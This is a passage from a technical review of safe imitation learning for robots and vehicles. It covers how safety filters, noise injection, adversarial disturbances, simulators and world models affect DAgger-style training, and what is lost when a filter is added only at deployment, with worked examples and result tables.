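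Suppose the learner proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter lowers it to 0.5, and the expert would have driven at 0.3. The learner's 0.8 is useless as a label for imitation because the network already produces it, but in reinforcement learning it can be the right action to record. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's choices, have to store the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions the policy did not choose, so they can store the filtered action and treat the filter as an expert. Cinun and Hu store the filtered action because it is the one that moved the robot.

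The filtered action is a problem as a label for imitation because it depends on the learner's mistake. If the learner had proposed 0.4 m/s, the filter would have left the action unchanged and the label would have been 0.4 m/s. A learner trained on such labels learns where the limit is, but not how to do the task.

DAgger trains on the expert's 0.3, whichever action the car carried out. This is the natural choice as long as the expert is safe. If the expert would also drive at 0.8, each retraining moves the learner back towards an action the filter has to block.

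Engineers can also pass the expert's action through the filter, which in that case gives a label of 0.5. But this label lies exactly on the constraint boundary, and the usual squared-error loss penalizes errors in both directions equally. Outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 therefore get the same loss, even though only 0.6 violates the constraint.

### Switching the filter off

A filter's guarantee covers the actions the machine carries out, not the ones the policy proposes. Training on the expert's labels should make unsafe proposals rarer, but no theorem about the filter limits how many remain.

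Removing the filter hurt performance less in SAFTER than it had with Gadipudi and colleagues' robots. On the training maps, Cinun and Hu's simulated robot reached its goal in 99.7% of runs with the filter and 95.1% without it, and all other runs ended in a collision or a fall. They also tested a policy trained with a simpler barrier filter, based only on the robot's present clearance. Its success rate fell from 90.1% to 76.6% when they switched the filter off. Even with the filter on, 8% of its runs failed, probably in part because a robot can satisfy such a filter and still have too little room to stop.

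These figures come from reinforcement learning and may not carry over to DAgger. During training, Cinun and Hu's algorithm calculated how a small change in the proposed action would alter the filtered action, and adjusted the network accordingly. When they replaced this calculation with a crude approximation but kept the same filter, success on the most unfamiliar maps fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. A DAgger learner receives only labels, so it has no such information about the filter. Even with the full method and the filter on, the robot failed in 38.6% of runs on those maps, which shows the limits of the guarantee.

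### Racing with an unsafe expert

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, used a filter during training to make a policy safe enough to drive without one. They trained the policy on a simulated racing car with DAgger. The expert was a fast planner that violated the constraints in 31 of 120 test runs, either by straying more than 0.55 m from the centre line or by pointing more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

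Their predictive filter tried 57 actions close to the proposed one. It chose the nearest action after which the car could still brake and steer back towards the centre line without leaving a slightly narrowed track. With this filter, the expert never violated the constraints, and its laps were only about 0.05 seconds slower. But a policy trained to copy the filtered expert still violated the constraints in 24 of 360 runs when run on its own.

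Cao and Borrelli's method alternates between an imitation step and a block of safety steps. The imitation step moves the network's outputs towards the expert's actions. In each safety step, the filter computes the safe action nearest to the network's output at each of a sample of states, and training moves the outputs towards those safe actions. If an imitation step raises the output from 0.45 to 0.6 m/s where the limit is 0.5, the safety steps pull it back towards 0.5. They make no correction where the output is 0.4, because that is already within the limit. The block grows from one safety step at the start of training to eight near the end of the 300 epochs.

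They compared this with the more common approach of adding a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss. The main comparison gave the safety term the same weight in both approaches. Apart from the filtered expert, every controller drove without a filter:

| Controller | Runs with a violation | Average lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 | 5.171 |
| Expert with filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 |
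| Policy copying the expert | 55 of 360 | 5.144 |
| Policy copying the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 5.189 |
| Penalty in the loss | 149 of 720 | 5.209 |
| Penalty in the loss, with as many filter calls as the full method | 41 of 720 | 5.192 |
| One safety step per imitation step | 84 of 720 | 5.142 |
| Growing blocks, safe actions computed once per block | 44 of 720 | 5.142 |
| Growing blocks, safe actions recomputed at every step | 7 of 720 | 5.139 |

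The full method, in the last row, had violations in 1% of runs and was as fast as the policy that only copied the expert. The table somewhat understates how well the penalty can work, because the penalty did better at a lower weight. At its best weight, it had violations in 21 of 360 runs, about six times the rate of the full method. The full method's 720 runs come from only six separately trained policies. Four of those had no violations, and the other two had five and two.

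Cao and Borrelli also prove that the method makes the policy's actions safe in the training states if each safety step consistently moves the actions towards the safe set. This condition did not hold in the race. Only 6% to 7.5% of the states needed a correction, but because a network uses the same weights for every state, 88% to 95% of the change from each block, measured in squared units, fell on states that needed no correction.

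The improvement came largely through the data. Cao and Borrelli took the data accumulated by the end of a training run and trained a new policy on it by plain imitation, without safety steps. The new policies had violations in 13 of 360 runs when the data came from a version of their method that used seven safety steps throughout, and in 110 of 360 when it came from ordinary DAgger. The original DAgger policies had violations in 55 runs, so retraining evidently added some noise, but 13 is well below that figure too. The same expert labeled both sets of data, but the learner had visited different states, and Cao and Borrelli think the expert's actions were safer in the states visited under their method.

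The training made the finished policy safer, but it did not make the roll-outs during training safe. Every ten epochs, Cao and Borrelli tested the current policy without the expert or the filter, and before epoch 90 nearly every run ended in a violation, whichever method they used. The runs that collected data also involved the expert, whose weight fell by 1% per epoch and was still 40% at epoch 90. They do not report violations for those runs, but the expert was unsafe too, and the method does not stop dangerous actions from reaching the car. On a physical track, the car would still need a filter or a safety driver to protect it.

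### Limits on the policies that collect data

A penalty in the loss can at least improve the first roll-out. In *Safe and Computational Efficient Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Driving*, Acerbo, Van der Auweraer and Tong trained a network to plan the next half second of lane keeping as a smooth curve. A few control points define the curve, which always stays within the area they span. The loss included a steep penalty for control points outside the lane, so a plan with no penalty stayed entirely inside the lane.

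In simulation, the learner without the penalty crashed on its first roll-out. The learner with the penalty stayed on the track and therefore collected more data. It performed very well after one round of added data, but it got worse after the second roll-out and eventually crashed too. Reducing the penalty after each round solved this problem. The penalty discourages unsafe plans but cannot rule them out, and a car may not follow its plan exactly.

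Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, place explicit conditions on every policy that collects data. Their algorithm, CMILe, starts with the expert in full control and then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy πₖ and record the states it visits.
2. Train a network π̂ₖ to copy the expert in those states, on the condition that its actions stay close on average to those of πₖ.
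3. Form the next policy as πₖ₊₁ = (1 − α)πₖ + απ̂ₖ, on the condition that it keeps the system stable. Here α is the share of the new network, not the rate constant of a filter.

The third step averages the two commands, while DAgger switches between them at random. Suppose α = 0.15, the expert steers at −0.2 and the first network at −0.4. The car then receives 0.85 × (−0.2) + 0.15 × (−0.4) = −0.23. The expert's share shrinks by 15% per round and is below 2% after 25 rounds. A final step removes the remaining share.

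The stability condition requires that if two cars start slightly apart, or one of them receives small extra steering inputs, the gap between them stays limited in proportion to these disturbances. The gap shrinks exponentially when the exponent a is 1, and more slowly when a is larger. Under this condition, the learner's errors act like small disturbances whose effects fade instead of building up.

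Let ε be the acceptable difference between the learner's and the expert's actions, added up over a run and averaged over runs, and let q be the number of weights in the network. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of roll-outs needed for a = 1 grows as q/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many, while doubling the length of each run, T, takes no more. For a = 1.5, the number grows as T^3.5, so doubling T takes about 11 times as many. For behaviour cloning under the same stability condition, it grows only as T^1.67, so doubling T takes about three times as many. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory shows no advantage over constrained cloning.

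The theory makes the demanding assumptions that engineers know the dynamics, the expert meets the stability condition, and the network can represent the expert's policy. A stable policy can also be unsafe, because it may reliably return to a path that runs too close to a wall. The theory does limit how far the learner strays from the expert on average. But if the deviation added up over a run averages 5 centimetres, the theory guarantees only that at most one run in ten strays by 50 centimetres or more, which is much weaker than a limit of 1 in 10,000.

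The experiments enforced these conditions only loosely. Tu and colleagues dropped the stability condition from their main implementation because it is hard to enforce in every state. In place of the closeness condition, they started each network from the previous one's weights and trained it with a small learning rate. In one series of tests, they added a penalty for instability. On the most stable version of the test system, the penalty reduced the typical distance between the learner's and the expert's final states from 0.34 to 0.15 for behaviour cloning, from 0.32 to 0.20 for DAgger, and from 0.20 to 0.17 for CMILe. On the least stable version, ordinary DAgger ended closer to the expert than CMILe (0.95 against 1.54). The tests measured how well the learner copied the expert, not how often it broke a safety constraint during training.

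### Projecting the weight updates

Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, apply the constraint to the network's weights. Their method, SCPO, starts with a cautious backup controller proven to be safe and adds the output of a neural network that initially outputs zero, so the first policy is identical to the backup. If every update starts from a safe policy and stays within a region of safe weights, all later policies are safe too.

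To estimate this region, SCPO uses a safety measure g, which it obtains by running the policy through a set of test scenarios. The policy passes if g is zero or negative. The method also assumes a limit ℓ on how sharply g can curve as the weights change. Take a network with a single weight, where g is now −1 and rises by 2 per unit of change, and let ℓ = 2. After a change of Δ, g is at most

−1 + 2Δ + Δ².

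This stays at or below zero up to Δ = 0.41. If the imitation step would make a change of 0.8, SCPO cuts it to 0.41, much as the filter cut the speed command.

A real network has too many weights to measure a slope for each. SCPO therefore considers only combinations of recent updates whose effect on g it has already measured. It then runs the resulting policy through the scenarios. If the policy fails, SCPO raises ℓ, which shrinks the estimated region, and tries again.

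Cao and colleagues tested SCPO with a deliberately harmful expert, which pushed a simulated object towards a target with aggressive and partly random commands. The learner began to behave more like the expert, but it could still bring the object safely to the target from every starting state where the backup could. The expert failed from a substantial share of those states.

SCPO checks whether an update is safe by running the updated policy in the scenarios, including after imitation steps it has not yet cut back. Some of those runs may violate the constraints, so the scenarios must run in a simulator if SCPO is to protect a physical machine. The safety of the policy that then goes onto the machine depends on how accurate the simulator is and how complete the scenarios are. Cao and colleagues leave open how best to choose the scenarios. They also describe the method as conservative, because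 the projection does not find new directions in which the policy could improve.

### What a strict filter hides

With a rate constant of 1 per second, the filter in our first example never lets the car approach an obstacle at 0.8 m/s when it is less than 0.8 m away. The roll-outs therefore contain no images of a car moving at that speed 0.2 m from an obstacle, and the expert never labels such a state. Yang and colleagues warn that filters can restrict exploration too much for robots with many joints.

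The missing states matter if engineers later remove the filter or it fails, but a policy that always runs behind a working filter will not reach them. Oh and colleagues prove that, in reinforcement learning, training behind a perfect filter need not reduce the performance a safe policy can achieve, as long as the same filter stays on after training.

Filters can also speed up learning, because a crash ends a run early and loses the data the rest of it would have provided. SAFTER reached a 90% success rate after about 4.1 million training steps, 31% fewer than the same learning algorithm needed without a filter.

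One compromise is a looser filter. With a rate constant of 4 per second, the car may drive at 0.8 m/s until it is 0.2 m from the obstacle, so the expert can label more of the difficult states. The model still predicts no collision, but there is less room for error. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.1 m, the car is actually 0.1 m away when the sensor reads 0.2 m.

A simulator can supply the missing states without this risk. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes how to train a camera-based filter to copy one that has more information. The training data include simulated runs with and without the original filter's corrections, so they cover the states reached in both. The original filter also labels altered versions of the recorded actions, which requires no further runs. These labels show how to handle other actions in the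 same states, but they can't add new states.

Data from old failures is also worth keeping. *FAITH* (2026), a reinforcement learning method, keeps unsafe and nearly unsafe experiences from earlier in training so that its filter does not forget them as the policy improves. DAgger already keeps the data from every round. But if a strict filter is on from the first round, a physical machine never produces unsafe or nearly unsafe examples, so they have to come from a simulator or an expert who demonstrates how to recover.

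## Can the training data be gathered without letting the learner act?

DAgger runs the learner to find out which states it gets into. If a planner or a person could bring the machine into roughly the same states, the expert could label them without a partly trained policy having to control anything dangerous. But those states result from the learner's mistakes, which a planner or person operating the machine safely has no reason to make.

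### A controller that leans towards the learner

Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, give control to a model predictive controller, the same kind of planner that Pan and colleagues used as their expert. At each time step t, it chooses the policy π that minimises

J_t(π) + λ · D(π ‖ π_θ).

J_t is the expected cost of the rest of the run, which includes a cost for coming too close to an obstacle, and π_θ is the learner. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero if they are identical. The weight λ determines how much the controller will sacrifice to act like the learner. Each step of a run has four parts:

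1. The learner computes an action from the camera image, but the machine does not carry it out.
2. The controller solves the problem above and sends its answer to the motors.
3. The controller solves the problem again without the λ term.
4. The computer stores this second answer as the label for the image.

The second calculation keeps the learner's mistakes out of the labels. An earlier method, coaching, moves the labels towards the learner's actions and did worse in Kahn and colleagues' tests.

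Suppose the best steering command is −0.2 and the learner proposes 0.2. The controller minimizes the sum of two penalties, which grow with the square of its distance from each command. If the penalties have equal weight, it steers at 0. Next to a wall, where departing from the best command might be penalized 19 times as heavily, it steers at −0.18. The controller therefore moves toward the learner's command where this is safe and stays close to the best command where departing from it is dangerous.

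With λ = 0, the controller ignores the learner, and the method becomes behaviour cloning. With a very large λ, the controller does whatever the learner proposes, and the method becomes DAgger with no help from the expert after the first round. Kahn and colleagues start at zero and raise λ until the controller's own costs begin to rise, and they found that a fairly broad range of values worked.

Kahn and colleagues tested PLATO on a simulated four-rotor drone in a winding canyon and a dense forest. The drone flew at 6 m/s through the canyon, which could turn by up to 45 degrees every half metre, and at 2 m/s between the trees. The learner received 30 laser distances or a 100-pixel camera image, while the controller received the exact state. They trained ten policies with each method, using two minutes of flight per round, and evaluated each policy on 20 flights after every round.

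During training, PLATO averaged less than one crash per round, about the same as a controller that ignored the learner. DAgger crashed many times once β fell, although a careful schedule reduced the number. When the surroundings changed from canyon to forest halfway through training, DAgger's learner, which had never seen a tree, crashed repeatedly, while PLATO still averaged less than one crash. PLATO's finished policies also flew without crashing for about as long as those from the best DAgger schedules, or longer. Still, an average of just under one crash per two minutes of flight would be far too high for a drone near people.

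The theory behind PLATO conflicts with its safety. If ε is the largest divergence between controller and learner at any step, the distance between the distributions of states they visit after t steps is at most 2t√ε. Kahn and colleagues need ε to shrink as 1/T² to get a bound on the learner's cost that grows only in proportion to T, as DAgger's does. With T = 100 and ε = 1/10,000, the bound on the distance reaches its largest possible value, 2, at the last step, so ε has to be smaller still. But if both policies add Gaussian noise of the same size to their commands, this ε already limits the difference between their average commands to 1.4% of the noise's standard deviation. A controller whose commands are this close to the learner's could hardly avoid a wall that the learner was flying towards. The low crash rates come from a λ chosen to keep the controller's costs down, and the tests don't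 show that it was large enough for the theorem to apply.

Kahn and colleagues left flights on real hardware to future work. On a real drone, the learner would fly alone for the first time after training. If a delay in processing the camera image made its commands overshoot and the drone oscillate, nobody would find out until that flight.

### Adding noise to the expert's commands

PLATO's controller has to be a program, since no person could calculate such a compromise many times a second. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) can use a human expert, who performs the task while a computer adds random noise to each command. The noise pushes the robot off course, the expert corrects it, and the corrections become training data.

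The noise should resemble the finished learner's errors, but that learner does not exist yet, so DART works in rounds. After each batch of demonstrations, it trains a learner, compares the learner's outputs with the expert's commands in the recorded states, and adjusts the noise to match. If the learner's steering errors have four times the variance of its braking errors, the steering noise gets four times the variance of the braking noise. The overall size of the noise is set by a guess at the finished learner's total error, which may be based on a similar project. The learner never controls the robot during data collection.

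On a simulated humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's total reward during training by only 5%, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert. The gap gives some idea of how much worse DAgger's roll-outs were, though reward is not a count of falls. In a physical test, four people trained a Toyota robot to reach for objects in clutter, and DART's policies performed 62% better on average than those trained by behavior cloning.

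Laskey and colleagues assume in their analysis that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which they admit may not be true of people. The noise also pushes equally in both directions, while a learner may always err in the same one. If a car moves 1 centimetre to the right at every step and nobody corrects it, it is a metre off course after 100 steps. Random pushes of the same size partly cancel and typically add up to about 10 centimetres. A roll-out of the learner would reveal a consistent drift, but DART's demonstrations may never reach the states that the drift leads to.

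### When noise or action chunking is enough

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues worked out two sets of conditions that prevent the exponential error growth that Simchowitz and colleagues described.

The conditions for noise concern the expert. The system must be stable while the expert controls it, so that disturbances die away. The dynamics, the expert and the learner must all be smooth, and the noise must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. The learner's squared error over a run is then at most a constant times

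(T/σ²) × its squared error on the training data,

where σ is the size of the noise. The error now grows in proportion to T, and more noise helps, up to the limit.

The computer has to store the command the expert intended, not the noisy one the robot carried out. In tests on a simulated running robot, training on the noisy commands produced very poor policies at high noise levels, while training on the intended ones improved the policy. Some of the runs, half of them in the theorem, also have to be free of noise. Otherwise the learner can be left with an error on the undisturbed path that more data does not remove. When both requirements were met, a single batch of demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger in the simulated tests.

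The smoothness condition is a problem for contact tasks, because a robot's motion changes abruptly when it hits or grips something. Zhang et al. also note that model predictive controllers, which Kahn et al. and Pan et al. used as experts, do not strictly satisfy the condition.

*Action chunking* requires no change to the demonstrations. The policy outputs a sequence of actions, and the machine carries out the whole sequence before the policy receives another observation. This works if the machine is stable without feedback, meaning that two copies started slightly apart and given the same commands move closer together. During each chunk, this stability shrinks any deviation, and the policy can't make it worse by reacting to it. Roughly, if the policy's next reaction can enlarge a deviation tenfold and each step shrinks it by 20%, a chunk must last at least 11 steps. With long enough chunks,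 the total error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the run. Predicting a long sequence but carrying out only its first action does not give this guarantee.

Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a built-in controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position. A car does not, because once it points slightly away from its lane, it keeps drifting until someone steers. Chunking made the policy much worse on the simulated running robot, which also lacks this stability. An engineer who wrongly assumes that a machine is stable might discover the mistake only when the policy runs on it.

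### Pushing the demonstrator towards danger

In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci and colleagues disturb the robot during demonstrations to steer it toward the states where a mistake matters most, which random noise seldom reaches. They use reachability analysis to compute a value V for every state, which is the smallest margin from failure the robot would have if it acted optimally against the worst possible disturbance. During a demonstration, the computer pushes the robot in the direction in which V falls fastest. It draws the maximum strength of the push at random at each step, partly so that the robot does not always end up close to failure. As in Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the labels are the expert's intended actions.

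In simulation, a wheeled robot had to drive around obstacles, with another model predictive controller as the expert. When the disturbance could reach 20% of the robot's maximum turning rate, the cloned policies collided in 19% of runs. When it could reach 60%, they collided in 7% of runs, and the cost of the collision-free runs was about 6% higher. Ordinary random noise and DART did not make the policies safer in this test.

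Ciftci and colleagues also had a person fly a small real quadrotor in two obstacle layouts, then tested the resulting policies in those layouts and two new ones. The policy trained on undisturbed flights collided in 11 of 20 runs, while the SAFE-GIL policy collided in none. Zero collisions in 20 runs rules out only collision rates above about 14%, but the difference between the policies is large.

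The disturbance makes the demonstrations themselves more dangerous. The car drifting towards a barrier at 1 m/s can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², so a driver who reacts after half a second needs 0.75 metres to stop the drift. If a disturbance keeps pushing the car towards the barrier with 60% of that acceleration, the drift reaches 1.6 m/s before the driver reacts, and only 0.8 m/s² remains to stop it. The car then needs 2.25 metres, which is more than most lanes leave on either side.

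Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge that a strong disturbance can lead to states from which the expert may not recover. They suggest running a safety filter during the demonstrations, and found that disturbances of 20% to 30% of the control range gave the best balance between safety and performance. The pilot of a small drone stands to one side with a game controller, but a driver sits in the car, so SAFE-GIL protects future passengers partly by putting the driver at greater risk.

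SAFE-GIL also depends on a model of the robot and a list of what counts as failure. In the quadrotor model, the drone tilts the moment it receives a command. When the team used the same model for a safety filter on the cloned policy, the real drone still collided in 40% of runs in one layout because of control delays. In a simulation without the delay, the filter kept the drone safe. A physical run can expose this kind of error, as well as hazards missing from the list, which the disturbance is not designed to push the robot towards.

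### Learned disturbances

In *Robotic Data Inoculation*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let a neural network choose the disturbance while a person steers a robot arm by remote control. The network adds a small, bounded adjustment to each command and holds it for half a second so that the person has time to respond. Although these adjustments serve as disturbances, the network is trained to help the person succeed. Early in training, its adjustments are nearly random and the person has to undo them. Later, its remaining mistakes should resemble those of a policy trained on the same data.

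Three operators used a real robot to collect several datasets for each of three tasks. The table shows how often cloned policies succeeded in 20 trials per dataset.

| Task | Undisturbed demonstrations | Random noise | Learned disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding a USB-C cable through a narrow port | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Balancing two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Removing a key from a keyboard | 63% | 69% | 72% |

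The differences on the keyboard task are small enough to be due to chance. On the cube task, most of the corrections came while the robot was placing and releasing the cubes, when nearly all failures occur. With random noise, many corrections came after the cubes were in place.

The operators' own success rate started lower than with undisturbed control, caught up about a quarter of the way through, and ended higher. The risk to the equipment is therefore greatest at the beginning, as it is with DAgger, but the limit on the disturbance keeps it small. Because of this limit, if the finished policy makes a mistake larger than the largest possible disturbance, only a roll-out will reveal it. The method also has to delay the person's commands while the network computes its correction, which is tolerable for a slow robot arm but much less so for a car.

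*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* adds the noise to the recordings afterwards, so it doesn't disturb the expert. It estimates the learner's typical error by comparing its predictions with recorded expert movements, creates artificial states at about that distance from the recorded path, and labels each with a smooth movement back to the path. In a simulated task with a three-jointed arm, this raised the success rate by an average of 2.8 points over ordinary HG-DAgger. It also matched the best of five fixed noise levels without requiring a search.

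The learner still has to act, because the recorded movements come from HG-DAgger interventions. The method saves expert time, but all its tests were in simulation, with a planner as the expert. In the more realistic of the two tasks, the artificial states kept the original camera image even though the arm was supposed to be elsewhere. Even so, the success rate after one round was 69%, compared with 57% for HG-DAgger. On a real robot in a cramped space, a roll-out might show that one of the artificial movements back to the path hits an obstacle.

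### Moving the roll-out into a simulator or a learned model

The learner can also act in a simulator, where its mistakes do no damage. *GSWorld* (2025) runs DAgger in a simulator that renders a robot's workspace almost photographically. When the learner fails, the simulator returns to an earlier state from which the task can still be solved, and a planner demonstrates the rest. Adding four rounds of 100 such demonstrations improved the policies both in the simulator and on real robots. The simulator has an advantage over physical roll-outs here, because it is extremely hard to return real objects to their exact positions before a failure. But if the simulator gets the friction of a surface wrong, the planner can demonstrate a recovery that fails in the real world because the object slips.

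A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what a robot's sensors will register after an action, often as video. It learns from recordings, so engineers don't have to build a simulator by hand. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes systems that use such models to reduce risky or irreversible physical interaction. Several projects have adapted the idea to imitation learning. *XPACE* (2026) generates video of a robot leaving its path and returning to it, discards unsuitable examples, and trains a policy on the rest together with expert data. The paper also describes Hi-WM, in which people correct the learner during roll-outs entirely inside the world model.

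A world model's errors can also build up over a long prediction. *WISE* (2026) therefore limits the length of its imagined roll-outs and starts them from situations a real robot has encountered. *TACO* (2026), which predicts touch as well as video, generates imagined corrections that start just before failures in real roll-outs. With 16 parts of imagined data to one part of real data, the average score on two tasks rose from 0.40 to 0.93. The imagined data replaced most of the physical corrections, but real failures were still needed to show where to make corrections.

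The quality of imagined data is hard to judge without a physical test. *DexTouch-WM* (2026) trained policies on 100 real and 100 imagined demonstrations, using two versions of its world model. One policy scored 0.60 at standing a bottle upright with data from the first version and zero with data from the second. At placing a phone, it scored 0.30 with the first and 0.60 with the second. A world model trained on few accidents may also predict that a risky movement will succeed. *FLEX-WAM* (2026) detects such errors by running the policy on a real robot and comparing the predicted outcome with the actual one, which helps correct the model but still requires the kind of physical run that the model was meant to replace.

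### Handheld devices instead of a robot

*SteerUMI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects data without a robot. A person performs the task with two handheld grippers that carry cameras and match the robot's grippers. The learner predicts actions from the camera images but does not control a robot. When its predictions differ too much from what the person does, the system marks the moment and trains on the rest of that demonstration. *HIL-UMI* (2026) had already run a policy alongside a person in this way.

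SteerUMI also allows for situations with two good actions. It samples ten predictions, takes their average distance from the person's action, and subtracts half the average distance between the predictions. Suppose the person passes an obstacle on the right, at +1. If all ten predictions are at −1, the score is 2. If five are at −1 and five at +1, the score is only 0.44, because the learner has evidently learned both routes.

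The person also wears a headset that displays the learner's predicted path and the places where it disagreed with earlier demonstrations. With this guidance, a further round of training raised the success rate at stacking cubes from 40% to 55%, but without it, the rate fell to 15%. Xu and colleagues think unguided corrections strayed too far from what the policy already did.

One experiment compared SteerUMI with HG-DAgger on the cube task, with 100 training episodes per round. SteerUMI used one set of handheld devices, and HG-DAgger used one robot. Scores measure progress through the task, with 1 for completion. HG-DAgger was well ahead after the first round, at 0.84 to 0.66, but only slightly ahead after the third, at 0.88 to 0.85. A SteerUMI round took about 100 minutes, compared with 150 for HG-DAgger, so the researchers added a fourth SteerUMI round, which raised its score to 0.94. Its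 four rounds took 410 minutes in total, compared with 460 for HG-DAgger's three. The experiment covered only one task, and HG-DAgger did not get a fourth round.

HG-DAgger probably led early because handheld devices cannot record everything that would happen if the learner acted. The person controls every movement, so the system can detect the learner's first mistake but not the state it would have led to, or the next mistake from there. The devices also do not reproduce the robot's motor delays or limited reach.

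Xu and colleagues tested the policies by running them on a physical robot after each round. The learner therefore still acts in the tests between rounds, even though handheld collection gathers the training data without it. On a machine that can hurt someone, a policy that scores 0.66 needs a safety driver, a filter or a barrier during those tests, as it would during a DAgger roll-out.

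## What is lost when the safety filter is added only at deployment?

A team that trains its policy in a simulator, under a safety driver or from handheld recordings can do without a safety filter until the policy is finished. A good filter added at that point will still block dangerous actions, but the policy has not been trained with a filter changing its actions. How much performance is lost depends on how often the filter changes an action and how well the policy performs in the situations that follow.

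### How a correction leads to an unfamiliar state

Suppose engineers trained a lane-keeping policy with DAgger in a simulator, without a filter. In the demonstrations, human drivers moved over early to pass a van parked partly in the lane. In the roll-outs, the learner sometimes reacted too late and hit the van, which ended the run. On a real road, the policy again reacts too late, but a filter brakes hard and steers left. The car misses the van and ends up angled across the lane marking, moving at walking pace.

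No demonstration or roll-out contains an image from that position, so the network's next command is little better than a guess. If the network steers back towards the van, the filter has to intervene again, and the car may get no further.

Adding the safety filter only at deployment causes a form of covariate shift. The filtered policy visits different states from the unfiltered one, and further DAgger rounds without the filter do not sample those states. Cao and Borrelli point out that a filter puts the constraints ahead of the task, so a machine can drift far from its intended course while the filter stays active.

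### A car that gets stuck on the side strip

Geiger and Straehle work out how large this loss can become by comparing two learners that imitate the same demonstrator. One trains with the filter and keeps it afterwards, while the other gets it only at deployment. Let ε be the distance between learner and demonstrator in how they divide their time among state-action pairs. If ε = 0.001, the share of time they spend in any set of these pairs differs by at most 0.1 percentage points. Let c be the highest possible cost of a single step, by the demonstrator's own standards.

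For the learner that trained with the filter, the expected cost of a run of T steps differs from the demonstrator's by at most

2εTc.

The total cost of a run is T times the average cost per step. The two averages can differ by at most 2εc, so the totals can differ by at most 2εcT, which is 0.2 when T = 100, ε = 0.001 and c = 1.

For the other learner, ε describes its behaviour without the filter, which does not limit its behaviour with the filter in the same way. Geiger and Straehle construct an example in which the extra cost is at least a constant times εT²c, until it reaches a ceiling proportional to T. The example has four states:

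1. The car follows another at a constant speed and a safe distance. The demonstrator is always in this state.
2. The car has accelerated slightly. It is still safe, but it is closing in on the car in front.
3. The car is too close to the one in front, which counts as unsafe.
4. The car is on the side strip next to the road.

At each step in state 1, the learner accelerates by mistake with a small probability δ. Without a filter, the car passes through state 2 into state 3, and the learner then brings it back to state 1. It learned to do this because the same mistake happened during training. The filter blocks the car from entering state 3, so the only safe action in state 2 is to move to the side strip. The learner has no data on how to leave the strip, so the car stays there for the rest of the run.

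In this construction δ is a quarter of ε, so for ε = 0.001 the learner makes the mistake in about one 100-step run in 40. Every step outside state 1 has a cost of 1. Without the filter, each mistake keeps the learner outside state 1 for three steps, so the average cost per run is 3/40, or 0.075. With the filter, the mistake comes on average halfway through the run and leaves the learner on the side strip for the remaining 50 steps, so the average cost is 50/40, or 1.25. Doubling the length of the run doubles both the chance of a mistake and the time spent on the side strip, so the average cost with the filter rises to about 5.

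The filter prevents every unsafe state in this example, but it makes the learner's average cost about 17 times as high. The cost measures only how well the car imitates the demonstrator, so a step on the side strip counts the same as a step dangerously close to another car, even though a passenger would probably prefer the side strip.

Geiger and Straehle also prove that the loss cannot grow faster than T². Their upper limit is 4εT²c/ν, where ν is the share of time the demonstrator spends in its least visited state. If the demonstrator divides its time equally among 100 states, then ν = 0.01 and the limit for our numbers is 4,000, although the loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100. The limit therefore shows how fast the loss can grow but is too loose to predict the loss in a particular project.

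### What the comparison assumes

The proofs assume finite numbers of states and actions, a cost that depends only on the state, a demonstrator that always acts safely, and a filter that changes only actions the demonstrator never takes. Geiger and Straehle expect the difference to be larger if the demonstrator is sometimes unsafe, since the filter would then have to change some behaviour the learner copied correctly.

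The most important assumption is that both learners reach the same ε. For the learner that trained with the filter, ε already describes the deployed system, so the 2εTc limit follows almost directly. But the theory doesn't show that training with a filter is as successful as training without one. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that their training method can be unstable and that a filter can make this worse. If the learner with the filter ended training at ε = 0.01, its limit would be 2 instead of 0.2, which is higher than the 1.25 for the car that gets stuck.

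The 2εTc limit holds in every environment, while the growth with T² comes from one environment designed to produce it. Geiger and Straehle note that a filter added at the end may do much better in practice. For example, a side strip causes no lasting loss if the demonstrations include a driver pulling back onto the road.

### A small difference on the motorway

Geiger and Straehle tested both arrangements on drone recordings of German motorways. They used about 1,500 trajectories of roughly 20 seconds each and kept 300 for testing. The learner replaced one car in a simulation, and the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

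The training method was generative adversarial imitation learning. A second network learns to distinguish the learner's driving from the human's, and training adjusts the learner to make the two harder to tell apart. Like DAgger, this method requires running the learner during training, but it doesn't need an expert to label the states the learner visits.

Without a filter, 11% to 13% of the runs ended in a crash or off the road. With the filter, none did, whether or not the learner had trained with it. The table shows how far the simulated car was from the human's recorded position after four seconds, for a policy that draws its actions from a normal distribution and for one that uses a more flexible distribution.

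| Type of policy | No filter | Filter only after training | Filter in both phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 1.32 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Flexible distribution | 1.22 | 1.72 | 1.69 |

When the safe actions were computed another way, the errors for the last column were 1.77 and 1.68. Training with the filter therefore reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.08, while using any filter increased it by about 0.4 or 0.5. Geiger and Straehle call the gap between the two filtered arrangements rather narrow and treat it only as a hint that their theory applies to average cases.

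The test was poorly suited to revealing a larger gap. Four seconds leave little time for errors to build up, and a car that stops on the side strip loses much more over a long drive. The simulation also removed vehicles once they were behind the learner's car, so a needless emergency stop could not cause a rear-end collision.

### Robot arms that stop colliding and stop working

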